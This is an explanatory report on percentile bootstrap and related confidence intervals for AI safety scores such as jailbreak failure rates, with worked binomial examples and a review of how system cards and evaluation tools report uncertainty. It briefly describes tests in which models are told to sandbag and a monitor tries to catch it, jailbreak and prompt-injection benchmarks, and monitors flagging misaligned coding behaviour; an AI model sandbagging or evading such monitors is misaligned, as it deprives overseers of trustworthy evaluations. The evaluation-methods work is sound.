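# Percentile bootstrap intervals for AI safety scores built from pass/fail and thresholded grading

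## What is a percentile bootstrap interval, and how is a safety score built?

The percentile bootstrap is a statistical method for putting an error bar on a number computed from a sample. The analyst draws many new datasets from the observed one, recomputes the number on each, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. AI safety researchers use it for scores such as a model's failure rate, which is the probability that the model gives an unsafe response to a prompt from the tested population. When the prompts are attacks, written to get around a model's safety training, this is usually called the attack success rate. A test covers only some of the prompts people might send, so the interval estimates how much the rate would vary if the test were repeated with fresh prompts.

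The technique goes back to Efron's *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). Statisticians have since learned a lot about when it fails, and many of the failures involve scores that change abruptly. Safety scores often change this way because they use yes/no labels, cutoffs, worst cases and rankings.

This report uses one example throughout. A tester draws 200 prompts from a large population of harmful prompts and sends each to a model once. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, gives each response a harm score from 1 to 10, and the tester counts a score of 7 or more as unsafe. Twelve responses are unsafe, so the observed failure rate is 12/200, or 6%.

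### The resampling procedure

For this example the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 observed ones, with replacement, so that a prompt can turn up several times or not at all. The result is a resample.
2. Compute the failure rate on the resample.
3. Repeat both steps B times, where B is typically in the thousands.
4. Sort the B failure rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the percentile bootstrap interval.

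Suppose a test has ten prompts, numbered 1 to 10, and prompts 3 and 8 drew unsafe responses, a rate of 20%. Drawing ten prompts at random with replacement might give 3, 7, 3, 10, 1, 8, 5, 5, 2, 9. This resample omits prompts 4 and 6 and includes prompt 3 twice. Three of its ten entries are unsafe, so its rate is 30%. Another resample might have a rate of 10%, or 20% again.

With all 200 prompts, each draw has a 6% chance of being an unsafe response. The number of unsafe responses in a resample therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 6% of the time. Its percentiles can be calculated without simulation. The 2.5th is 6 unsafe responses and the 97.5th is 19, so the interval is 3.0% to 9.5%. Efron used 0/1 data like this as the "simplest possible example" of the bootstrap and showed that it gives the textbook variance of the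 observed rate, which is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of observations.

Most scores have no such shortcut, so analysts simulate, and the number of resamples, B, matters a little. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates the B needed for a 95% chance that the share of resampled scores beyond an endpoint is between 2.25% and 2.75%, where the target is 2.5%. The simulated share has a standard deviation of √(0.025 × 0.975 / B), so B must be about 15,000. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, a framework for evaluating language models at scale, describes the same procedure with B = 1,000. In the running example, the upper end would land on a neighbouring value (9.0% or 10.0%) in more than one run out of ten with 1,000 resamples, and practically never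 with 10,000.

Increasing B does not add data. A million resamples of the 200 prompts would still cluster around 6%, whatever the model's true failure rate is. If the tester happened to draw an unusually easy set of prompts, every resample would come from that same easy set. Hesterberg explains that resampling only gauges the accuracy of the original estimate and does not improve it, in answer to people who distrust the method because it seems to create data out of nothing. A larger B reduces the simulation noise but not the uncertainty from testing only 200 prompts.

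Ideally, the tester would measure that uncertainty by drawing 200 fresh prompts from the population many times and watching the failure rate vary. That is too expensive, so the bootstrap resamples the observed prompts, using them as a stand-in for the population. This is reasonable when the sample resembles the population and the resampling imitates the way the data arose. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which also has 200 prompts, uses 5,000 resamples of whole prompts, keeping all the models' responses to each prompt together. It treats prompts as the independent units and excludes judge error and differences between training runs from the interval's scope.

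### Three intervals from the same resamples

The percentile interval is one of several an analyst can compute from a single set of resamples. Here, T is the true score, S is the observed score and R is a resampled score.

| Interval | Ends | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of R | 3.0% to 9.5% |
| Standard-error | S minus and plus 1.96 times the standard deviation of R | 2.7% to 9.3% |
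| Basic (centred) | 2S minus the 97.5th percentile of R, and 2S minus the 2.5th | 2.5% to 9.0% |

The standard-error interval uses only the spread of the resampled scores, here 1.7 percentage points, so it is always symmetric. The basic interval is based on the assumption that R − S behaves like S − T, where R is the resampled score, S the observed score and T the true score. A resampled score 3.5 points above the observed score then suggests that the observed score could be 3.5 points above the true score, so the interval must extend 3.5 points below the observed score. The percentile interval extends 3.5 points above it instead, which makes the two intervals mirror images.

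The basic interval often does worse than the percentile interval, although its logic looks cleaner. It assumes that the gap between the estimate and the true value has the same distribution whatever the true value is. In Efron's original paper, the resampled medians of 13 observations agreed closely with a standard confidence interval, while the argument from gaps gave that interval's reflection about the median. The assumption also fails for failure rates. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 1.2 points when the true rate is 3% and 2.1 points when it is 9.5%, so if the observed rate is 6%, a true rate well above it is easier to reconcile with the data than one equally far below. The interval should therefore extend further above 6% than below, but the basic interval does the opposite. Hesterberg calls the basic interval "almost the worst of everything" and keeps it for teaching.

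The percentile interval works poorly when a score is biased. For example, the largest of several noisy rates is too high on average. The observed score includes this bias once, and the resampled scores include it twice because they are computed in the same way from data that are already noisy. The percentile interval therefore shifts up, when it should shift down to compensate. The standard-error interval stays centred on the observed score, so it includes the bias once. The basic interval does poorly with lopsided data, but it handles this case well if the bias is about the same whatever the true rates are.

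These differences can be large. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scores models by how strongly their internal activations separate contrasting prompts, using 16 pairs of prompts and 1,000 resamples. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 8.37 on harmful content, but its percentile interval was 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below the score. The paper attributes this to the scoring method, which picks whichever direction in the activations best separates the pairs being tested and so inflates the score. Reflecting the interval around the score would give 8.79 to 13.10, which lies entirely above the score and, if the explanation is right, is further from the truth. A standard-error interval would automatically contain 8.37, which would hide the problem.

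Unlike the other intervals, the percentile interval keeps its meaning when the analyst transforms the score with an increasing function, such as a logarithm, because its ends go through the same function. In Hesterberg's example of disease rates, the percentile interval for a ratio of two risks is 1.31 to 3.70, and the ends of the interval for the ratio's logarithm are the logarithms of those two numbers. The standard-error interval includes "no difference" on one of these scales and excludes it on the other.

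### Coverage and consistency

Coverage is the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the true value, and a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. In the running example, if many testers each drew 200 fresh prompts and computed an interval by the same method, coverage would be the share of their intervals that contained the model's true failure rate. Coverage is a property of the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or misses it. Hesterberg also requires the misses to split evenly, with 2.5% on each side. That seems right for safety work, because an interval wholly below the true failure rate makes a model look safer than it is, and an interval that is too high in another study doesn't make up for that.

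The bootstrap is consistent if, as the sample grows, the spread of resampled scores (R) around the observed score (S) comes to match the spread of observed scores around the true score (T). The Kolmogorov distance measures the mismatch. It is the largest difference, over all numbers x, between the probability that R − S is at most x, with the data held fixed, and the probability that S − T is at most x. Consistency means that this distance shrinks to zero. *On the Conditional Consistency of the Bootstrap* (Kojevnikov, 2026) uses this distance in a more general setting, where a shared shock affects all the observations at once, to show that percentile bootstrap intervals have the right coverage in the limit.

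The basic interval requires only a consistent bootstrap and a continuous limiting distribution for the errors. The percentile interval also requires that distribution to be symmetric around zero, because it uses the opposite tails from the basic interval. The standard-error interval requires it to be normal. The errors of an average approach a normal distribution centred at zero, so the differences between the intervals shrink as the number of prompts grows, but they may not shrink for a maximum.

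Consistency also does not guarantee 95% coverage in a study of ordinary size, such as one with 200 prompts. Percentile intervals for low failure rates sometimes have lower coverage at that size.

### From a prompt to a score

To build a safety score, the tester runs the model one or more times on each prompt. Each run is called an attempt. The judge assesses each response. If the judge gives a graded score, the tester applies a response-level cutoff, such as counting a harm score of 7 or more as unsafe. If a prompt has several attempts, the tester combines them into one result for that prompt. The safety score is the average of the results over all prompts.

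*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these steps. It tests whether chatbots misuse stored facts about a user, for instance by bringing a memory from one part of the user's life into an unrelated question. It has 200 test items for this kind of leakage, and the model answers each one three times. A judge model scores every answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. An item fails if at least one of its three answers fails, on the reasoning that a single inappropriate use of memory can do serious harm. Averaging the item results gives an any-of-k rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response in k attempts (here k = 3). GPT-5.2 got the best result, 4.0% (eight items out of 200), with a bootstrap interval of 1.5% to 7.0%.

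That benchmark applies two discrete steps before averaging, the cutoff at 3 and the rule about three answers. Together they reduce each item to a single 0 or 1, so the data have the same form as in the running example.

Each of these choices affects what the score measures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attacks on model safeguards, shows how large the effect can be. When unchanged harmful requests were sent several times, the attack success rate was 100% if the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% if a judge model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. A bootstrap interval around the 100% would have zero width, because every resample of a column of ones contains only ones. Resampling prompts keeps the judge and the attempt rule fixed, so the interval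 describes whatever quantity they define.

Some reports give only the average. Others give the rate for the worst category of prompts, rank several models by their averages, or apply a score-level cutoff, which turns the average into a verdict. If a model needs a failure rate below 5% to pass, for example, the model in the running example does not pass, because its rate is 6%. The activation study has two score-level cutoffs, a PASS line at 3.5 and a CRITICAL line at 2.0. Of its 42 percentile intervals (14 models, three concepts each), 26 cross the PASS line, so for most combinations of model and concept, a different set of prompt pairs could easily have changed the verdict.

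### Smooth scores, kinks and jumps

Statisticians usually state the conditions for the bootstrap in terms of smoothness. A score is smooth if a small change in an underlying rate changes the score by approximately a fixed multiple of that change, and the multiple is the same whether the rate rises or falls. An average is smooth. A score is not smooth at a kink, where it is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, or at a jump, where a small change in the rates changes the score abruptly.

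All three appear if the running example's 200 prompts fall into two categories of 100, call them weapons and fraud, with six unsafe responses in each. Hold fraud at six and let the weapons count vary:

| Unsafe weapons responses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Rate in the worst category | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
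| Verdict ("pass" below 5%) | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The overall rate rises in equal steps. The worst-category rate stays flat up to six, where the two categories tie, and then rises. The verdict changes between three and four, a difference of one response.

Smoothness matters because, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the bootstrap has to reproduce the linear part of the score's response to sampling noise. Efron gave a short version of the argument for data with a finite number of categories, which includes labelled responses. The observed rates scatter around the true ones, and the resampled rates scatter around the observed ones in nearly the same way. If the score's slope is continuous and nonzero near the true rates, both kinds of scatter affect the score in practically the same way, and the two distributions of the score agree in the limit. *Bootstrap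 Methods in Econometrics* (2018) lists averages and smooth functions of averages, including regression slopes, as statistics this argument covers. It does not cover medians and other percentiles of the data, though the bootstrap works for some of them for other reasons.

The argument fails at a kink, where the score has two slopes. The true rates may be exactly tied while the noisy observed rates are not, and then the resamples scatter around the wrong point. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) shows that consistency carries over to any transformed score that is fully differentiable, but can fail when the score has only separate slopes in separate directions. The paper also shows that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent if the errors of the transformed score do not approach a bell curve. A jump is worse, because the score has no slope there. The problem is smaller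 away from these points. If one category's true failure rate is far above the other's, the maximum is just that category's rate, and with enough prompts it behaves like any average.

So whether the interval works depends on where the discrete step comes in the calculation. PersistBench applies its cutoff at 3 to single answers, producing 200 zeros and ones whose average changes smoothly with the rate at which items fail. A 5% pass mark applies to the average itself, so no later averaging smooths the jump between pass and fail.

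## How do published safety evaluations report their uncertainty?

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Uncertainty reporting can vary within a single card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives intervals for some scores, names the method for a few of those intervals, and reports other scores as percentages without intervals.

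### The jailbreak table

OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks (attacks meant to get around safety training) on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts. The card gives the share of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, so the failure rate is 100% minus the figure shown. These are the results for four of the five models:

| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe | Cybersecurity |
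|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) | 89.5% (86.0–92.2) | 90.5% (87.1–93.1) | 79.8% (75.4–83.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) |

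OpenAI does not say how it calculated the bracketed intervals or how many prompts it used. The interval widths allow a rough estimate of the number of prompts. About 360 independent prompts would produce an interval of 5.1 points either side of 59.0%. The prompts may not be independent, however, since attacks by the same attacker model may rely on the same trick. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

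The intervals also differ in shape between models. Every interval for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna extends 0.5 to 0.9 points further below the reported rate than above it. For Astra the difference is only 0.1 to 0.3 points, although its rates are mostly closer to 100%, where intervals are normally more lopsided. OpenAI added the Sol and Luna results almost three weeks after it first published the card and may have computed them differently, but the shapes alone aren't enough to identify the methods it used.

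The interval method hardly matters for most comparisons in the table. For example, any reasonable method would give scores of 5.8% and 97.3% intervals that don't overlap. The method matters more for Astra and Luna on cybersecurity, where the intervals overlap and sampling noise could explain the four-point gap.

The bracketed intervals also don't account for how OpenAI chose the attacks. It had instructed the attacker models to jailbreak GPT models, and it says the two older models' low scores are expected for that reason. The intervals therefore apply to attacks of this kind and not to ordinary traffic.

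### Named methods and bare percentages

OpenAI does name a method for its tests of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. It told models to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and on 50 coding tasks, with three samples of each, and checked whether a monitor noticed. The error bars are 95% Wilson intervals. For an observed rate r from n observations, the Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p for which

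|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard-error interval uses r instead of p under the square root. Using p means comparing each candidate for the true rate with the data using the sampling noise expected at that rate.

The formula needs a value for n, and OpenAI does not explain whether three samples of one question count as one observation or three. The choice can change the interval's width considerably. Both models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to 68.9% when they were told to sandbag. Around that rate, the interval extends about 4.5 points each way with 400 observations and 2.6 points with 1,200.

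The bootstrap appears once in the card, for an outside test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. The caption mentions a 95% bootstrap interval for Astra, but not whether the institute resampled problems, attempts or both.

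Some of the scores closest to real use have no interval. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces, with email, sales software and similar tools, and measured how often they caused harm such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data. Astra did so in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% when it also received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI concludes that the policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes. The evidence is convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, but much less so for Astra. The table does not give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate the intervals themselves. If each condition had 1,000 separate tasks, the standard error of the difference for Astra would be 0.8 points, twice the observed change. Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

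The card also reports its refusal test results to three decimal places without error bars. The share of harmless biology requests handled without over-refusal fell from 0.989 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.978 for Astra, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. For cybersecurity, the card averages safety scores graded from 0 to 1 across several sources of test conversations.

OpenAI sometimes omits results that are based on very little data. In one group of tests, a monitor tries to detect a property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI does not report a result if there are fewer than three positive cases. This is a low threshold, because with three cases the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In another comparison, Astra's apparent advantage depended mostly on two cases that the monitor had missed for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI read both cases and decided that the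 difference was not a meaningful improvement. Reading the cases is good practice, and probably more informative than calculating an interval from two of them.

### What a reader can recover from counts

If a report gives the counts behind a rate but no interval, readers can compute the interval themselves. OpenAI gives counts for a simulation based on its employees' coding sessions. It took 54,218 past tasks, had each model produce a new final turn, and used an automated monitor to grade each response for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at severity 3 or above, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

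OpenAI describes the difference between 34 flags and 73 as 53% fewer flags. If the flags are independent, the logarithm of the ratio 34/73 has a standard error of about √(1/34 + 1/73), or 0.21, which gives a 95% interval of 30% to 69% for the reduction. OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-6 Sol, on 50,319 tasks, and found 42 flags against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 36% fewer. The same calculation gives an interval of 6% to 57%, so the true improvement could be quite small. The precision depends mainly on the few dozen flags, even though both simulations had more than 50,000 tasks. These intervals are approximate. They would be too narrow if the tasks are related, and could be too wide because both models received the same tasks.

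The card also covers dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. They passed 45 of 49 tests of whether they adapt when a user's permissions change mid-task, a rate of 91.8% with a Wilson interval of 81% to 97%. With various limits on the agent's reasoning, the pass rate was between 92.2% and 93.3%. OpenAI sees no clear trend, but a test this small could detect only a large one.

### Significance without an interval

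Some comparisons come only with a statement about statistical significance. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes a decline on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant, and does the same for several declines in the smaller GPT-6 models. It names no statistical test in these passages. A non-significant decline may mean that the models are equally safe or that the evaluation was too small to detect a difference, and an interval would help to distinguish the two.

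OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a significance test for one comparison. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, generated a new final reply with GPT-5.6 Sol, and labelled the replies automatically for banned content. It compared the rates with those from a simulation of GPT-5.5, using a two-sided Fisher exact test. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed if the two models had the same true rate. OpenAI called a change significant if that probability was below 0.1. The two significant changes were a rise in banned sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in banned mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%.

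OpenAI notes that it did not correct for multiple comparisons. At a significance threshold of 0.1, a category with no real change has up to a 10% chance of appearing significant, so ten such categories would produce up to one false alarm on average. This may be a sensible tradeoff for a safety check, since missing a real increase may be worse than investigating a false alarm.

Elsewhere, the July card reports results for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads) as rates without intervals. The three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.910, 0.946 and 0.897 on attacks through search and other tools, but the card doesn't show whether they would rank in the same order on a new set of attacks.

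### What evaluation software offers

Many evaluators take their error bars from software such as Inspect, UK AISI's toolkit for running model evaluations. According to its documentation page *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's scorers typically report an accuracy and its standard error. Analysts can also request a bootstrap standard error, which uses 1,000 resamples by default.

Inspect offers three kinds of interval for an average. The default is a Student-t interval, a standard-error interval with a multiplier slightly above 1.96 because the spread is estimated from the data. The other two are the percentile bootstrap, with or without clustering, and the Wilson interval. For the running example, the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 10.2%, higher at both ends than the percentile interval of 3.0% to 9.5%.

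UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no scores because it stays between 0 and 1 and works well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Most of the scores in this report are yes/no, so following this advice means using the Wilson interval instead of the bootstrap for a plain failure rate.

One example in Inspect's documentation prints a pass rate, the share of responses scoring at or above a threshold, next to the mean score and a standard error. That standard error is for the mean of the raw scores, not the pass rate. If the harm scores in the running example had a standard deviation of 2 on the ten-point scale, Inspect would print a standard error of 0.14 harm-score points next to a failure rate whose own standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The tester can avoid confusing the two by applying the cutoff inside the scorer, so that Inspect receives zeros and ones and can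 compute a Wilson interval from them.

The setting for repeated attempts also changes the error bar. By default, Inspect averages the attempts on each prompt before it computes the standard error, so each prompt counts as one observation. If an analyst switches off this averaging without asking for clustering, Inspect counts every attempt as a separate observation. For a model that gave the same result in all five attempts on each prompt, this would shrink the standard error by a factor of 2.2 without adding any information.

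NVIDIA's evaluation software can also compute a 95% bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples. The table below compares these tools with the practice in the two system cards.

| Source | Score | Uncertainty reported | Method named | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Refusal of fixed jailbreaks | 95% intervals | None | Number of prompts, unit of sampling |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Detection of sandbagging | 95% error bars | Wilson | Whether three samples count as one observation |
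| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI's mathematics test | 95% interval for Astra | Bootstrap | What was resampled |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Harm in simulated workplaces | None | None | Number of tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Forecast rates of banned content | Significance at 0.1 | Fisher exact test | Correction for several comparisons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Resistance to prompt injection | None | None | Number of attacks |
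| UK AISI, Inspect | Any average | Standard error, optional interval | Student-t, percentile bootstrap or Wilson | Analyst's choice |
| NVIDIA | Evaluation metrics | 95% interval | Bootstrap | Analyst's choice of data |

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary and preliminary. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims. OpenAI's jailbreak table includes an interval, so it meets the first of these recommendations, but its workplace table does not.

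An interval is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which quantity it describes. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

NIST's draft covers automated benchmarks, and the agency expects to write guidance for other kinds of evaluation later. A fixed list of jailbreaks scored by an automatic judge seems to count as an automated benchmark, but a test with an attacker that adapts to the model's answers fits less well.

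The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators, building on the NIST draft. The guide advises them to use a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items, and to compare automatic scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. Both would help with safety scores, but the guide does not cover the interpretation of results, red-team testing (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes automated tests of refusal, so it does not cover attack success rates.

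## Is the bootstrap valid for an average of pass/fail results?

Yes, the bootstrap is valid here because the failure rate is an average, and the bootstrap is consistent for averages. This is true even if each response's score jumps at a cutoff, as when a harm score of 7 or more counts as unsafe. It assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population and that the tester fixed the cutoff before seeing the results. Even then, the percentile interval is somewhat unreliable in small tests, and simple formulas do better.

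### Why a response-level cutoff is harmless

The failure rate is the probability that a response's harm score is 7 or more. Suppose the population of prompts changes, so that 90% of prompts come from the old population, where the failure rate is 6%, and 10% come from a new source, where it is 30%. The new failure rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 30%, or 8.4%. The same arithmetic works for any mixture. If T(F) is the failure rate in a population F, and a share ε of prompts comes from another population G, then

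T((1 − ε)F + εG) = (1 − ε)T(F) + εT(G).

So the failure rate is an exactly linear function of the population distribution, which is as smooth as a score can be.

The grade still jumps at 7, but resampling never moves a response across that threshold, because it changes how many times each response counts and not its harm score. A response with a score of 6 is safe in every resample that includes it. A pass mark on the finished average is different, because the resampled averages fall on both sides of it.

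The bootstrap is consistent here because of the central limit theorem. With n prompts, the observed rate r varies around the true rate p with variance p(1 − p)/n, and the resampled rates vary around r with variance r(1 − r)/n. As n grows, both distributions approach a bell curve and r approaches p, so the distribution of the resampled rates around r comes to match that of r around p. This argument applies only when p is fixed and strictly between 0 and 1.

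### The interval without simulation

The running example's interval came from a binomial distribution, without simulation, and this works for any pass/fail data. If s of the n responses were unsafe, the number of unsafe responses in a resample has exactly a Binomial(n, s/n) distribution, and the probability of k unsafe responses is

C(n, k) × (s/n)^k × (1 − s/n)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Efron lists direct calculation of this kind as the first of three ways to carry out a bootstrap, ahead of simulation.

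In the running example s is 12 and n is 200. These are the cumulative probabilities near the two ends of the interval:

| Unsafe responses in the resample | Probability of at most this many |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 4.1% |
| 18 | 96.7% |
| 19 | 98.2% |

The 2.5th percentile is the smallest count whose cumulative probability reaches 2.5%, which is 6. The 97.5th percentile, defined the same way, is 19. The interval, 3.0% to 9.5%, contains about 96.4% of the resamples, slightly more than the nominal 95%, because counts are whole numbers and no pair of them leaves exactly 2.5% of resamples outside each end.

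Readers can also use the formula to check published intervals. PersistBench reported eight failures in 200 items for GPT-5.2, with a bootstrap interval of 1.5% to 7.0%. The percentiles of a Binomial(200, 0.04) count are 3 and 14, and dividing them by 200 gives the same interval.

The interval thus depends only on s and n. Two analysts with the same counts can get different intervals only because of simulation noise or different percentile conventions. A more elaborate bootstrap can't extract more information from the same pass/fail results.

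### Errors in small samples

The first error is that the interval is slightly too narrow. On average, r(1 − r) is smaller than p(1 − p) by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so the resamples vary a little less than they should. The percentile interval also makes no allowance for having estimated the spread from the data, as a Student-t interval does. Hesterberg corrects both with an "expanded" percentile interval, which replaces the 2.5% in each tail with

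Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the Student-t multiplier for n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten prompts this means the 0.9th and 99.1st percentiles, a large change. With 200 prompts it means the 2.4th and 97.6th. In the running example those percentiles are still 6 and 19, so the interval stays the same.

A more serious problem is that the spread of the resamples depends on the observed rate, while the real spread depends on the unknown true rate. Suppose the true rate is 6% but a tester finds only six failures in 200 prompts. The resamples then scatter around 3% with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, although the real standard deviation is 1.7 points. The percentile interval is 1.0% to 5.5%, which excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval for the same data is 1.4% to 6.4%.

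When failure rates are low, most intervals that miss the true rate fall below it, making the model look too safe. If testers draw an easy set of prompts, the measured failure rate is low and the interval is also short, so it doesn't extend far enough to include the true rate. A hard set gives a high rate but a longer interval, which usually does include it.

The third error arises because the number of failures must be a whole number. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed how badly this affects the standard-error (Wald) interval. With 100 observations, the interval's coverage is 95.2% if the true failure rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. A sample with exactly six failures gives an interval whose upper end is 10.65%, so once the true rate rises above that point, the interval from every such sample misses it. About 4% of samples have exactly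 six failures, so coverage drops by about that much.

Coverage does not improve steadily with more data. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. For a true rate of 20%, coverage is better with 30 observations than with 98. Any method that doesn't add random noise of its own has some oscillation in coverage, although the size varies a lot between methods.

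Those figures are for the standard-error interval, but the percentile interval has the same problem. Its coverage can be calculated exactly, by working out the interval for every possible count and adding up the probabilities of the counts whose interval contains the truth. For 200 prompts the results are:

| Method | True rate | Coverage | Interval wholly below the truth | Interval wholly above the truth |
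|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 6.00% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 6.01% | 90.8% | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Wilson | 6.00% | 94.9% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Wilson | 6.01% | 94.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

Coverage drops from 94.9% to 90.8% because the percentile interval for samples with seven failures ends at exactly 6.0%. As the true rate rises further towards 6.5%, coverage recovers to about 93%.

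The last two columns seem more important for safety than the total. At a true rate of 6%, the percentile interval has almost perfect coverage, but in more than four fifths of its misses the interval lies below the true rate. Brown and colleagues attribute the standard-error interval's errors to the whole-number effect and the binomial distribution's skewness. The whole-number effect dominates for two-sided intervals, but skewness can matter more for one-sided ones. The one-sided case applies to an evaluator who mostly wants to know how high the failure rate might be, because they use only the upper end of the interval.

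### The Wilson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the mismatch in spread because it uses the sampling noise expected at each candidate rate p. Its condition, with z for 1.96, is |r − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), and squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2nr + z²)p + nr² ≤ 0.

The ends of the interval are the two roots:

(r + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²)).

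For 12 failures in 200, the quadratic is 203.84p² − 27.84p + 0.72, and its roots are 3.5% and 10.2%. The centre of the interval is 6.8%, slightly above the observed rate of 6%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains the shift as a weighted average. Because z² is about 4, the centre is what the observed rate would be after adding roughly four imaginary observations, two failures and two passes. These additions have little effect on a sample of 200 but a large effect on a sample of ten.

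A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then after s failures in n prompts the distribution of the true rate is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s),

whose density is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For the running example the distribution is Beta(13, 189), and the interval is again 3.5% to 10.2%. Given the prior, the true rate lies in this range with 95% probability, which is what many people wrongly take an ordinary confidence interval to mean.

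The uniform prior suits a safety-trained model poorly because it makes a 90% failure rate as likely as a 1% rate. With 200 prompts, this has little effect. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), adds half a failure and half a pass instead of one of each, which gives a slightly lower interval.

Here are the intervals that several methods give for 12 failures in 200:

| Method | How it works | Interval |
|---|---|---|
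| Percentile bootstrap | Percentiles of Binomial(200, 0.06) | 3.0% to 9.5% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | Adds one failure and one pass before resampling | 3.5% to 9.9% |
| Wilson | Solves the quadratic above | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Beta, uniform prior | Percentiles of Beta(13, 189) | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | Percentiles of Beta(12.5, 188.5) | 3.3% to 9.9% |
| Agresti–Coull | Adds two failures and two passes, then uses the standard-error formula | 3.4% to 10.3% |
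| Clopper–Pearson | Inverts exact binomial tests | 3.1% to 10.2% |

The methods' lower ends agree to within a percentage point, and so do their upper ends. Reporting the percentile interval for a dozen failures in 200 prompts is therefore not a serious mistake. Every interval in the table includes 5%, so no choice of method would settle whether the true failure rate is below a 5% pass mark.

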